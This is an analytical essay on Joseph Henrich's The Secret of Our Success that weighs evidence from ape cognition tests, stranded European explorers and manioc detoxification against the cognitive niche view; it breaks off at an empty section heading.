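# Joseph Henrich's The Secret of Our Success: Arguments and Evidence

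## What the book claims about human intelligence

*The Secret of Our Success* (2015) is about why humans dominate the earth. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist in Harvard University's Department of Human Evolutionary Biology, wrote it for general readers and draws on fieldwork, laboratory experiments and evolutionary theory. Humans are slow, weak and bad at climbing trees, and their guts cannot detoxify poisonous plants. People who have to fend for themselves in the wild often fail to find food or build a shelter. Yet people live in nearly every habitat on land. Henrich argues that they can do this because they inherit know-how from earlier generations and improve it, and that nobody is clever enough to survive without it.

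*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) dates the human exit from Africa to between 50,000 and 60,000 years ago. People then spread quickly, reaching Australia by 45,000 years ago, the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago, and almost the southern tip of South America by 13,000 years ago. Some of these tropical foragers moved into a treeless steppe where the temperature fell to −20 °C for months at a time. They needed tailored clothing, solid shelters and knowledge of unfamiliar prey, and local genetic change provided rather little of this.

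The obvious explanation for human success is that humans are smarter than other animals. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker hold a careful version of this view, and they call the human way of life the cognitive niche. They argue that broad problems are much harder to solve than narrow ones, so natural selection builds minds out of many special-purpose mechanisms, each for one recurring problem such as choosing a mate or finding food. These mechanisms give an animal what they call dedicated intelligence, which lets it cope with the surroundings its ancestors faced. In their view, only humans also have improvisational intelligence, which lets them reason about cause and effect, try out ideas in a mental model of the world, and invent a trap or a poison for a place their ancestors never saw. Pinker describes such tricks as "devised on the fly in endless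 combinations suitable to the local ecology".

Tooby, Cosmides and Pinker agree that people learn from each other, above all through language, and that this makes information much easier to get. Boyd and colleagues think the average human is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning, causal reasoning and guessing what others think. So the dispute is about whether intelligence is enough for a group of bright people, dropped somewhere unfamiliar, to work out how to survive there within their own lifetimes. If it is, culture only saves each generation some work. Henrich thinks it is not, and he bases much of his case on stranded European explorers who starved.

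In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) extend the disagreement with Pinker to modern invention. They quote his account of how it happens ("some person knuckles down, racks his brain, musters his ingenuity") and reply that calculus, the telephone and natural selection each had more than one inventor because the ingredients were already in circulation. This is good evidence against the idea of the lone genius, but weaker evidence against the cognitive niche hypothesis, since somebody still had to put the ingredients together.

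### How know-how builds up

Henrich classifies learning by the role other people play in it, in a passage that *The swashbuckling anthropologist* (Clarke and Heyes, 2017) quotes at length before criticising it. Individual learning is learning by observing or acting on the environment oneself, including by trial and error. Social learning is any learning that other individuals influence, even slightly. For example, someone who spends time near a person cracking nuts with rocks will be around rocks and nuts more often, and so is more likely to discover for himself that rocks can open nuts. Cultural learning is Henrich's name for a more sophisticated kind of social learning, in which the learner seeks information from others by copying them or inferring their goals and beliefs.

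When enough people learn from each other for long enough, improvements can build up over generations until a practice exceeds what one person could invent in a lifetime. This process is called cumulative cultural evolution. Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2015), in *Cultural Evolution*, explain the mechanism with a young hunter who does not know how long to make his arrows. He finds the three hunters who bring home the most game and copies the average length of their arrows.

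An example with invented numbers shows where this leads. Suppose the best arrow length for hunting the local game is 90 centimetres, but nobody knows this, and the hunters' arrows range from 60 to 70. One hunter measures carelessly, makes his arrows 76 centimetres long, and brings home the most meat. The next two best hunters use 70 and 67, so every youngster who copies the top three aims for (76 + 70 + 67) ÷ 3 = 71 centimetres, which is longer than anyone's arrows except the careless hunter's. The youngsters copy imperfectly, so their arrows range from 66 to 77. If the three best hunters among them use 77, 75 and 73, the third generation aims for 75. Arrows stop getting longer at around 90 centimetres, because beyond that length they work less well.

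Nobody in the story understands how arrows fly. The improvement arose by accident and persisted because people copied the best hunters. The example assumes that arrow length affects hunting success often enough to make the best hunters worth copying. If luck decided who came home with meat, the average arrow length would just drift.

A patient hunter could probably find the right length by himself in a few seasons of trials. But an arrow also has a point, a shaft and feathers, which can all be improved in the same slow way, and the population can keep improving them after he dies. Eventually the whole design becomes more than he could have worked out alone.

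### Dependence, blind copying and genes

Henrich makes three claims, any of which could be false without the others being false. The first is that people depend on know-how they could not invent alone. The second is that people do well to copy practices they do not understand, because many useful practices are causally opaque, meaning that they work although their users do not know why. His best-known example is the treatment of manioc, a poisonous root. The third is that culture has shaped human genes. In a passage that Collins (2016) quotes in *Henrich's The Secret of Our Success*, he says that cultural evolution became "the primary driver of our species genetic evolution" perhaps two million years ago.

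People could depend on inherited know-how without copying it blindly, though the arrow story makes the two easy to confuse. A student who learns calculus could never have invented it, yet she can follow each step of a proof and would object to a step that made no sense. A whole society might be like her, unable to rebuild its know-how from nothing but able to see why each piece works once somebody demonstrates it. Its members would have every reason to learn from others but little reason to copy what they could not follow. Pinker could accept most of this without giving up the cognitive niche. The claim about genes also needs its own evidence, since people might have relied on culture for a very long time without their genes changing much in response.

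### Children, chimpanzees and orangutans

If raw brainpower explains human success, people should outperform other apes at thinking in general, even before they have been taught much. Henrich relies on a test of this prediction by Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same battery of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The chimpanzees lived in African sanctuaries and averaged ten years old, and the orangutans lived in an Indonesian care centre and averaged six. Each participant worked through 16 tasks, made up of 38 items, in three to five hours spread over several days.

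The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward as it moved, picking the larger of two quantities, and using a stick to reach food. In the social tasks, participants had to copy a solution an experimenter demonstrated, understand a hint about where a reward was, follow someone's gaze, or work out what a person was trying and failing to do. The last two test "theory of mind", the ability to judge what others see, want or believe.

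| Proportion of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Space | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Quantities | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Causality | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| **All social tasks** | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Social learning | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Communication | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Theory of mind | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

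Although human brains are roughly three times the size of other great apes' brains, the children only matched the chimpanzees on the physical tasks. They did far better than the chimpanzees on social learning. Henrich's chart of these results leaves out communication and theory of mind, where the children also led, so their advantage was wider than the chart shows.

A single task produced the tie on causal reasoning, the ability that Tooby, Cosmides and Pinker credit for human success. The children beat the chimpanzees on the other three causality tasks: finding a hidden reward from the noise it made (0.85 against 0.61), finding it from a telltale shape (0.83 against 0.68), and telling useful tools from useless ones (0.71 against 0.61). The chimpanzees won the fourth, getting food with a stick, by 0.74 to 0.23, but each participant had only one try at it. Without it, the children average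 about 0.80 and the chimpanzees about 0.63. Herrmann and colleagues noticed the pattern and allowed that the distinctive human gift might be for understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's minds as a special case, a reading that supports the cognitive niche view much more than the study's main result does.

Henrich adds two contests in which chimpanzees seem to outdo human adults. In one, numerals flash on a screen, white squares replace them, and the player must touch the squares in numerical order. According to Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown*, students and a young chimpanzee named Ayumu both got about 80 percent right when the numerals stayed up for 650 milliseconds. At 210 milliseconds the students dropped to about 40 percent, while Ayumu stayed near 80. But Ayumu had practised, unlike the students. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals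 in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) gave two people practice, and their accuracy then matched Ayumu's. The sample is tiny, but it is enough to show that humans can reach that accuracy.

Ayumu kept his lead on a harder version with nine numerals, in which the squares appear once the player touches the lowest number. *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (Martin, Bhui and colleagues, 2014) reports that he scored above 80 percent with a first touch at about two-thirds of a second, and that no human had matched his speed and accuracy together.

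The other contest comes from the same paper. Two players each press Left or Right. The Matcher wins if the choices agree, and the Mismatcher wins if they differ. Henrich gives the rewards in a passage that The Scholar's Stage's *The Marvelous Machiavellian Mind Reader* reproduces. The Matcher gets 4 for a match on Left and 1 for a match on Right, and the Mismatcher gets 2 for any mismatch. At the Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy. Let *q* be the chance that the Mismatcher presses Left. The Matcher then expects 4*q* from pressing Left and 1 − *q* from pressing Right. The Matcher could exploit any difference between these, so the Mismatcher must set 4*q* = 1 − *q*. This gives *q* = 0.2, which means pressing Right 80 percent of the time. The Matcher should split evenly, because the Mismatcher's reward is the same on both sides. Each player's equilibrium mix depends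 on the *other* player's rewards, which the experimenters did not reveal.

Chimpanzees in the Mismatcher's role pressed Right 79 percent of the time. Across both roles, they missed the equilibrium by 0.02 on average, whereas people in Japan and Guinea missed it by about 0.13. The chimpanzees played many more rounds, but the gap remained when Martin and colleagues compared only the first 400. The chimpanzees were also mothers playing their own offspring for food, while the people were strangers who could not talk to each other. Martin and colleagues doubt that these differences explain the gap, though they want closer comparisons.

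Henrich suggests that people did worse because humans imitate automatically, which makes the Mismatcher lose points. The blog The Scholar's Stage doubts this, citing the anthropologist Olivier Morin, who argues that people copy little of what they see and choose it with care. It favors an idea from Kenneth Payne, a writer on strategy, that people lose because they try to read the opponent's mind when they should be tracking the odds. The experiment does not show which explanation is right. Playing a game that rewards near-random choices is also very different from working out how to build a shelter, so the chimpanzees' win is only limited evidence against the cognitive niche hypothesis.

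None of these tests measures untaught human intelligence, because the toddlers had been talking for about a year and learning from other people for longer. Herrmann and colleagues chose their age because it comes before reading, written arithmetic and school, and it is probably as close to untaught as a study can ethically get. If early learning helped the children with the physical tasks, their tie with the chimpanzees overstates their untaught ability. But the age difference put the children at a disadvantage, since they were two and a half and still immature, while the chimpanzees were ten on average. Human adults reason about objects far better than toddlers do, and nobody can tell from this study how much of that gain comes from maturing and how much from culture. The social scores raise a similar problem. Clarke and Heyes object that Henrich tends to treat an ability as genetic if it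 develops before the age of five or if chimpanzees have less of it, and a child can learn a great deal by that age.

### Rats and the definition of cultural learning

Small children learn from others much better than apes do, and Henrich needs to explain what is special about how they learn. Clarke and Heyes think he has not done so. He defines cultural learning partly by the learner's active search for information, which includes animals he would surely want to exclude. Before its first solid meal, a young rat seeks out a feeding adult from its colony and eats whatever the adult is eating, and so learns which local foods are safe. Because the rat actively looks for an adult, rather than learning as a by-product of living near adults, it seems to qualify as a cultural learner. An ability that humans share with rats is unlikely to explain human success.

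Henrich could tighten the definition by requiring the learner to imitate body movements or to infer goals and beliefs, both of which look distinctively human. But that would exclude some of his main examples, such as people's tendency to copy the majority (conformist bias) and to copy those who are older, more successful or more like themselves. Researchers have found each of these tendencies in other animals, and Clarke and Heyes think ordinary attention explains most of them. A crowd, for example, is easier to notice than one individual. They also doubt that imitating movements matters for most crafts. A person learning to make stone tools needs to know the angle and force of the hammer stone's strike, and can find the right arm movements through practice.

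The objection weakens the definition more than the claim about dependence. The gap between 0.86 and 0.10 exists whatever we call it, and people could rely on inherited know-how even if they acquired it with the same mental equipment as rats and merely used that equipment more. The claim about blind copying is harder to defend. As Clarke and Heyes point out, a learner who works out what an expert wants, and what the expert knows about getting it, does not seem to be adopting a practice without asking what it is for. If inferring goals and beliefs sets human learners apart, they should understand more of what they copy than any other animal does.

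## Stranded explorers and the limits of individual ingenuity

Tests on toddlers cannot show whether adults could work out how to live somewhere unfamiliar, so Henrich turns to history. Boyd and colleagues call his evidence "the lost European explorer experiment". It is a natural experiment, meaning that accident rather than a scientist set up the comparison. A mishap strands a party of capable adults who badly want to live and have months to think. A local population thrives nearby, which suggests that the place can feed people. If intelligence is enough, as the cognitive niche view seems to imply, the explorers should cope. But they typically starve, or survive because local people help them. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) notes that they even have an advantage over most foragers, because they are mostly fit young men with no children or old people to feed.

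The local people act as the control group, so the comparison depends on how closely their circumstances matched the explorers'. If the locals lived on the other side of the island, or in much smaller groups, the explorers may have died for reasons other than a lack of local knowledge.

### Franklin's men

Sir John Franklin left England in May 1845 with two ships, 129 men and food for three years, to look for a sea route around the north of America. In September 1846 ice trapped the ships north-west of King William Island, in what is now Arctic Canada. Bayne (2020), in *Why Ross Survived When Franklin Died*, traces what happened through two notes the crew left on the island. The first, from May 1847, ended "all well". Franklin died that June, and by April 1848 nine officers and fifteen men were dead. The remaining 105 abandoned the ships and set off, hauling sledges, for a river more than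 200 miles away, but all of them died. According to Carleton College's *Searches & Final Moments*, Inuit later told the explorer John Rae about some 40 men who had bought a little seal meat and moved on.

Boyd and colleagues ask the reader to imagine being marooned on the same island in November. Winter months there average between −25 and −35 °C. The Inuit of the region made parkas from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and sewed them with sinew. They wore five layers on their feet. They lived on the sea ice in domed snow houses about three metres high, with an entrance tunnel lower than the main room to keep the heat in. The inside could reach 10 to 20 °C. The island has no trees, so they burned seal fat in carved soapstone lamps with moss wicks. The lamps also melted ice for drinking water.

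They got the fat by hunting seals at their breathing holes in the ice. A hunter needed a hole with snow around it, because a seal can hear footsteps on bare ice. He opened the hole, smelled it to check that a seal still used it, and felt the shape of the chamber below with a curved piece of antler. Then he covered most of the hole again, put a bit of down over the gap, and stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours. When the down moved, he drove his harpoon in with all his weight. The harpoon's head came off the shaft but stayed on a line, which he held until the seal tired.

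Boyd and colleagues describe King William Island as "rich in animal resources" and point out that the name of its main harbour, Uqsuqtuuq, means "lots of fat". Franklin's men had the same improvisational intelligence as the Inuit and two years to use it, but Boyd and colleagues argue that they starved because they lacked local knowledge.

The two years are misleading because the men spent most of that time living on board and eating naval rations, so they had little reason to practise hunting seals. By the time they had to live off the land, they were short of food and probably had scurvy.

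It is also doubtful that the island offered the men plentiful food. Uqsuqtuuq is on the south-east coast, and the men came ashore in the north-west. In the journal *Polar Record*, Janice Cavell, a historian of Arctic exploration, cites Rae, later traders, and Leopold McClintock, who searched the island for traces of the expedition, as evidence that the Inuit avoided the western shore. She also argues that the party was too large to live by hunting. Bayne also says that the men walked along the west and south of the island, where there were hardly any animals and Inuit came only in small parties to hunt seals.

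In April 1831 Inuit supplied John Ross's earlier expedition with 250 pounds of fish, enough fresh food for his crew of just over 20 for 14 days. At the same ration, 105 men would have finished it in about three days. The whole Inuit community Ross knew had barely a hundred people, and Bayne thinks the land could not have supported more.

Cavell is arguing against the charge that the men died because British prejudice made them too proud to live as the Inuit did. Her evidence is a good answer to that charge, since Inuit methods would not have fed so many people on that shore. But it also weakens Henrich's argument. If Cavell is right, most of the 105 men who left the ships would have died even if they had known everything the local Inuit knew. Their deaths are therefore not evidence that ignorance killed them, and Henrich's best-known case loses most of its force. The case still doesn't show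 that clever people can survive without know-how, since Franklin's men died.

Some of Franklin's men might have lived if they had acted sooner. A party of eight went ashore in May 1847, and Bayne thinks they would have reached Inuit villages that already knew white explorers if they had carried on east. The villagers could have given small groups fresh food and warm clothes, and shown them how to build snow houses. But the men had no interpreter, and they would have needed to know where to find the people and the game.

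### Ross, Rae and Amundsen

John Ross and his nephew James spent four winters in the region, from 1829 to 1833, in a party of 23. Three men died, only one of them from scurvy. In January 1830 about a hundred Inuit settled near their ship. James already spoke Inuktitut, the Inuit language, and the ship's carpenter won goodwill by making a wooden leg for a man maimed by a polar bear.

Within six weeks the crew were on their way to having enough skin clothing for a long stay. They bought 220 salmon in the summer of 1830 and 2,800 the next year, and learned to trap animals. They never learned to build a proper snow house, so they piled snow over a frame of spars and canvas. They also handled dogs poorly. On one journey James drove eight of them so hard that only two survived.

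The Rosses spent their last two winters without seeing any Inuit. In the fourth winter they ate foxes they had trapped, two bears and a seal that James had shot, and flour and preserved vegetables from a navy ship wrecked years before. Its stores also included the coal they used and the boats in which they escaped. So they survived on a mixture of Inuit goods, Inuit skills and British supplies.

Rae, who worked for the fur-trading Hudson's Bay Company, travelled in small parties, always with an Inuit interpreter, and aimed to live off the land. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen brought a small crew and a well-stocked ship to King William Island in 1903 and stayed for two winters. Boyd and colleagues describe how he sought out the local Inuit, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds. He then completed the first voyage through the North-West Passage.

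Amundsen succeeded on the same island where Franklin failed, but what he learned was not the only difference between them. Amundsen had far fewer men to feed, and he took the channel east of the island, nearer to the people and the game. Nobody can tell how much of the difference in outcome came from what he learned. The survivors' experience does support Henrich in one respect, because none of them worked out how to live in the Arctic by himself.

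### Burke and Wills

Robert O'Hara Burke and William Wills are a better example, because they starved at a place where local people were finding food. They left Melbourne in August 1860 on a lavish expedition to cross Australia from south to north. Burke had no experience of exploring. With John King and Charles Gray, they got close to the north coast in February 1861 and turned back. Gray died on the way. According to the National Museum of Australia, the other three reached their depot on Cooper Creek on 21 April, about nine hours after the men waiting there had left. They found a month's supplies, tried to cross the desert to a police station, ran out of water and returned to the creek.

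The Yandruwandha, the Aboriginal people of the area, gave them fish and cakes of nardoo, a small fern whose hard spore cases people pound into flour. The anthropologist Philip Clarke, in a chapter on the expedition in Milparinka Heritage and Tourism Association's *The Yarli Project 2* (2023), describes how badly the explorers used this help. Burke once refused a gift of fish and ordered King to fire his revolver. After the explorers left the Yandruwandha, they wanted to make the cakes themselves but did not know which plant to look for, and Wills searched for a nardoo tree. A week later, on 17 May, King noticed the spore cases on the ground, and the three men thought they were saved.

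Burke and Wills pounded nardoo and ate it for about six weeks while getting weaker. Wills wrote that "starvation on nardoo is by no means very unpleasant", apart from the weakness. Both men died around the end of June. Nardoo contains thiaminase, an enzyme that breaks down vitamin B1. Without this vitamin the body cannot use its food properly, so the men could waste away even with full stomachs. The deficiency causes beriberi, a disease that brings weakness and nerve damage.

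King went to find the Yandruwandha, who took him in. Women gave him nardoo each day, men sometimes gave him fish, and he shot birds for them in return. A relief party found him alive on 15 September. He had permanent nerve damage and died at 33.

Accounts of how the Yandruwandha prepared the plant differ a good deal, which complicates the conclusion that they knew how to remove the poison and the explorers did not. Philip Clarke lists pounding, rinsing and baking. The BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* describes roasting, grinding with water and exposure to ash, with each step making the enzyme less harmful. ANPSA, a native plant society, describes a thin paste that people ate raw or cooked, and explains that plenty of water washes away or dilutes the enzyme.

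The account by Edwin Welch, a member of the relief party, fits the theory worst. In *The Tragedy of Cooper's Creek*, Welch says the women sprinkled a little water on the flour while grinding it, and the raw paste ran down a groove into a dish, which people passed around until it was empty. Nobody heated the paste or poured any water away, so most of the enzyme probably stayed in it.

Diet could explain why this did the Yandruwandha little harm. Friends of the Australian National Botanic Gardens' *Burke and Wills and Nardoo* attributes their safety both to their preparation of nardoo, which only partly neutralised the enzyme, and to a varied diet, which supplied the vitamins. The Yandruwandha caught fish by stretching fine nets across the water holes at night. Burke and Wills had no such nets and ate little besides nardoo. King's recovery is not evidence for one explanation over the other,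 because he got properly made nardoo and better food at the same time.

Two other members of the expedition, Lyons and McPherson, had got lost the previous summer and survived for weeks on small amounts of nardoo flour, which they baked into cakes or made into porridge. But they had stayed with local people and had not recently walked across a continent and back, so their survival does not settle the matter either. The varied diet seems the safer explanation, with the preparation helping in part.

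The case supports Henrich's claim about dependence on cultural know-how whichever explanation is right, because fishing with nets and making flour both require it. Which explanation is right matters more for his claim about blind copying. If the preparation removed little of the poison, nardoo is a poor example of a practice that protects people without their knowing why. The explorers also came close to copying the preparation. They had seen the cakes, found the plant and borrowed a grinding stone, and may have missed only a step or two, or the fish eaten with the cakes.

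### Convicts, frontiersmen and camels

Other strandings took place in much milder environments. In 1822 Alexander Pearce and seven other convicts escaped from a prison camp in Tasmania and spent three months in green forest with a steel axe. According to Chudek and colleagues, they could feed themselves only by stealing from Aboriginal foragers and eating each other. But as fugitives, they had little time to learn to hunt.

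Lieutenant Isaac Strain's party had more advantages. In 1854 he led 27 Americans, many of them experienced frontiersmen, into the forest of Darién in Panama, against the advice of the local Cuna people. When their fishhook broke, they could not make another that worked. They also failed to make spears, weirs and canoes, and poisoned themselves with plants and a toad. Most lived on palm nuts, which damaged their teeth. Six men died before a British survey team arrived with Cuna guides and canoes. The men had plenty of wood and a river full of fish, so it is hard to blame their surroundings. Still, 21 of them found enough food to survive, in terrible condition, until help came.

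Animals can do better than explorers in new places. Burke's expedition took 27 camels, and descendants of the camels that settlers imported and later released now run wild across the Australian interior, though nobody taught them what to eat. Chudek and colleagues imagine a contest in which 20 people and 20 capuchin monkeys from Costa Rica parachute into a central African forest with no equipment, and they expect more monkeys than people to be alive after six months. The camels are a weak comparison because their ancestors had already adapted to deserts. The monkeys would be a fairer one, but nobody has run the contest.

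### Famous failures and crude substitutes

Henrich's cases may be unrepresentative because disasters make better stories. A party that got lost, lived off the land for a month and walked home is unlikely to end up in a book. The cases therefore cannot show how often stranded people die. Some castaways did well, such as Alexander Selkirk, a Scottish sailor who lived alone on a Pacific island for more than four years after 1704, eating mainly goats that earlier sailors had left there. But he had a gun, a mild climate and an animal he already knew how to eat, so he had little need to invent new ways to survive. The best evidence against Henrich would be a group that lived for years in a harsh and unfamiliar place with no local help and few supplies. Such a group may exist, and looking for one would test his argument much better than adding more cases like his.

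The other objection is that a castaway does not need the full local toolkit. Slate Star Codex quotes Henrich's account of seal hunting, which includes the antler probe, a spike of polar bear bone, and a soapstone lamp to cook the meat. Franklin's men could have made a harpoon from ship's iron, and they might not have needed to cook the meat, since Inuit ate much of theirs raw. Henrich also describes how people in Tierra del Fuego made arrows in 14 steps with seven tools and six materials, but a much worse arrow might still have killed something. Listing every step of the local method shows how much the locals knew but exaggerates how much a stranger has to discover to get food.

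This objection is right about the lists. Ross's men never learned to build snow houses, but they survived at −35 °C under canvas heaped with snow. But the canvas, coal and guns came from Britain, and no sailor could have produced them alone either, so Ross had replaced some Inuit know-how with British know-how. Strain's men did need only some way to eat, but they could not make a fishhook to use in the river in front of them.

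These cases are therefore good evidence that people depend on others over weeks and months. Once their stores ran low, able adults could not quickly find a decent way to live, and those who lasted longest relied on local people or on things other people had made. The cases are weaker evidence about what people could work out in a lifetime, because none of these groups had years of good health and regular meals in which to experiment.

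## Manioc, prestige and copying without understanding

Nardoo is a doubtful example of a practice that protects people without their knowing why. Henrich's main example is manioc (cassava), a starchy root that feeds hundreds of millions of people in the tropics. It grows in poor soil, survives drought, and contains cyanide, which helps keep pests away.

Some manioc varieties contain less than 10 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram of fresh root, and others more than 500. Below about 100 milligrams, the root counts as sweet, and people only need to boil it. Above that, it counts as bitter and takes much more work to make safe. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon could live on sweet manioc, but Wilson and Dufour (2002), in *Why "Bitter" Cassava?*, report that they mainly grow bitter kinds. *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop* suggests they do so because bitter plants yield more.

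### How Tukanoan women remove the poison

The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reproduces much of Henrich's chapter on manioc. Tukanoan women scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate it into fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid to make a drink. They leave the fibre and starch to sit for two more days, then bake them into a kind of bread. The work takes about a quarter of their day.

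The steps work because manioc cells store linamarin, a sugar compound that can release cyanide, apart from the enzyme that breaks it down. Grating the root bursts the cells and mixes the two, so the cyanide comes out before anyone eats. Cyanide dissolves in water and evaporates easily, so washing and heating then remove it. Boiling a whole root works badly because the heat destroys the enzyme while most of the linamarin is still intact, and gut bacteria can release the cyanide later. According to *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides*, boiling or baking whole roots or pieces usually leaves at least half the cyanide.

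Darna Dufour, the anthropologist whose measurements Henrich uses, found that the cyanide fell at every stage until very little was left. Amazonian methods typically remove 97 to 99 percent of it. Measurements of flour-making in Brazil show that some steps can remove much more than others. In one recipe, roots with 160 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram still had 149 after grinding, but pressing reduced that to 68 and roasting to 5. In another, four days of soaking reduced the cyanide from 321 to 64, so waiting can remove a lot of it, at least when the roots are under water.

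Henrich asks what would happen if a self-reliant Tukanoan mother tried to improve the procedure. She decides its purpose is to remove the bitter taste, and finds she can do that with much less work. Her family eats the food, nobody vomits, and she has more time for her children. Years or decades later, the family develops goitres or nerve damage from the remaining cyanide. She could hardly work out the cause, because the harm comes so slowly and she has probably never seen cyanide poisoning, which the traditional method prevents. Henrich concludes that she would have done better to trust the custom, and that natural selection has favoured people who do.

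Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, support one part of this when they say that cyanide does serious long-term harm in amounts too small to taste. But the story works better for shortcuts that remove most of the poison but not all of it, because the danger then stays hidden. If the mother just boiled roots with 500 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram, they might keep 250, far above the level that counts as unsafe. Her family could well fall ill within hours, and she would learn her mistake.

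### Sour bread

The obvious shortcut would be to skip the final two-day wait. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, and Olivier Morin argue in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?* that Tukanoan women have an ordinary reason not to. They asked Dufour whether the wait changes the taste. She replied that it lets the dough ferment, which gives the bread a sourdough flavour and a better texture. People often commented on how well a woman made her bread.

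Mercier and Morin also point out that the tiring steps come early, when the benefits are easy to notice, since the food stops being bitter and stops making people sick. Dufour describes the wait as "costly in time, but not effort". Mercier and Morin place the boiling before the wait, whereas in Henrich's account the women boil only the liquid, but their argument does not depend on this.

The argument depends on whether the early steps do anything noticeable that boiling would not. Henrich thinks boiling is enough to deal with the bitterness, and if so, bitterness cannot explain why women spend hours grating. But people also grate and press sweet manioc, which needs no detoxifying, because they want flour and bread that keep much longer than fresh roots. *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop* reports that the food a Tukanoan woman intends to make matters most when she chooses a variety. A cook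 who wants bread has to do much of the work anyway, so the quarter of her day spent processing manioc is a poor measure of how much she does on faith.

The Tukanoans might like sour bread only because they grew up with it. Henrich argues that people can learn to enjoy food they would naturally dislike. His example is chili peppers, which cause pain, but which Mexican children gradually come to like without anyone forcing them. Mercier and Morin accept that conformist bias, the tendency to copy the majority, could have kept people waiting while they developed a taste for the sour bread. They propose giving people from several cultures bread made with and without the wait. If most people everywhere prefer the sour bread, taste alone could sustain the practice. If only people who grew up with it prefer it, Henrich's explanation remains possible.

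Part of Henrich's claim would hold under either result. A woman who waits because she likes the bread still does not know that waiting protects her children's nerves, so the health benefit is causally opaque to her. But she is not copying blindly, because she has a reason she can check every time she bakes. Henrich needs cases in which people keep up a burdensome practice without any such reason, and manioc does not seem to be one.

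### Poisoning in Africa

The spread of manioc to Africa was something like an experiment, because the crop arrived from the 1600s onwards without the people who knew how to prepare it. Henrich says that Africans began eating badly processed manioc and that it harmed them. The worst known result is konzo, a disease that suddenly and permanently weakens or paralyses the legs. Nzwalo and Cliff (2011), in *Konzo*, counted 6,788 reported cases up to 2009 and think the real number is much higher.

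One of the largest outbreaks came in 1981, when drought struck Nampula province in northern Mozambique and people lived almost entirely on manioc. *Konzo and continuing cyanide intoxication from cassava in Mozambique* (2011) reports over 1,100 cases. Doctors first suspected a virus. Hans Rosling, a Swedish doctor working there, described the cause in *Factfulness*, in a passage that a reader posted in reply to Mercier and Morin. Everyone knew the roots needed three days of processing. But the harvest had failed, the government was paying record prices for processed manioc, and poor farmers sold all of theirs. They came home so hungry that they ate roots straight from the field.

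Mercier answered that these sounded like the symptoms of acute poisoning, which people can easily connect with a meal. Acute poisoning does cause vomiting and dizziness about four to six hours after eating, but konzo follows several weeks of a high-cyanide diet. The disease got its name in the Congo, where *konzo* was a charm that hunters used with traps to weaken the legs of wild animals. People there blamed the paralysis on sorcery or divine punishment, which supports Henrich's view that slow poisoning is hard to trace to food.

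It does not show that independent thinking caused the poisoning, because Rosling's farmers knew the rule and broke it because they were starving. Cliff, Nicala and colleagues (1997) report that war had a similar effect in the early 1990s, when Mozambican communities made bitter manioc their staple and took shortcuts in preparing it. In the worst-affected area, 30 people in every 1,000 had konzo. Even people who followed every step may have been at risk in 1981, because drought raises the cyanide in the root, sometimes beyond what the usual methods can remove.

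Africans did develop good methods, and many of them remove about as much cyanide as the Amazonian ones. The difference in health may come partly from diet, because the body needs sulphur from protein to neutralise cyanide, and Amazonian manioc growers eat a lot of fish. This is a serious problem for the story about the self-reliant mother, because her family might have stayed healthy even after she dropped a step if they ate enough fish.

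People have also been slow to adopt a protective step when they could not see its benefit. Health workers taught villagers in Mozambique and the Democratic Republic of Congo to wet their manioc flour to remove more cyanide. *Use of the wetting method on cassava flour in three konzo villages* reports that between 68 and 94 percent of households adopted the method in the Congo, where there were new cases of konzo every year. In two Mozambican villages with few or no new cases, 30 to 40 percent did, and in a third village even fewer. This was new advice from outsiders, so the villagers had no custom to trust, and conformist bias would have discouraged the change until most of their neighbours had made it. But the difference in uptake suggests that people pay attention to whether a tedious step does them any good.

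### How a useful step could spread

In a 2025 interview, Patel's *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, Henrich explained how the last steps of manioc processing could become common even if cooks cannot see what those steps do for their health. Suppose one family happens to process its manioc more thoroughly than its neighbours do. The family is healthier and raises more children. Other people admire the family and copy many of its habits, including its recipes, without needing to know that the recipes caused the good health.

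A made-up example shows how fast this could work. Suppose 100 of 1,000 households wait two days before baking, and 5 percent of them become visibly ill, compared with 20 percent of the rest. That leaves 95 healthy households that wait and 720 that do not. If each new household copies a healthy one at random, the share that waits rises from 10 percent to 95 ÷ 815, or about 12 percent, in one generation. If the illness rates stay the same, it takes about 26 generations, or 650 years at 25 years per generation, to reach 90 percent.

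The time depends heavily on how much the practice helps. If 5 percent of the households that wait fall ill, compared with 6 percent of the others, the same change takes about 415 generations. That is more than 10,000 years, longer than the perhaps 8,000 years since people domesticated manioc. In a real village, chance would also often outweigh such a small difference, and the extra work might make careful households look poorer.

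Patel raised this problem with spices. Henrich's book cites a study of 4,578 traditional recipes by the biologists Jennifer Billing and Paul Sherman, who found that people in hot climates use more spices, and more of those that kill bacteria best. Henrich thinks healthier families spread these recipes too. Patel asked how anyone could notice such a small benefit. Henrich answered that before refrigeration the benefit may have been large, since diarrhoea killed so many children, and that culture can pick up small advantages over perhaps 1,000 years. The first answer is better, because recipes and climates may not stay the same for that long.

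### Respect as a guide

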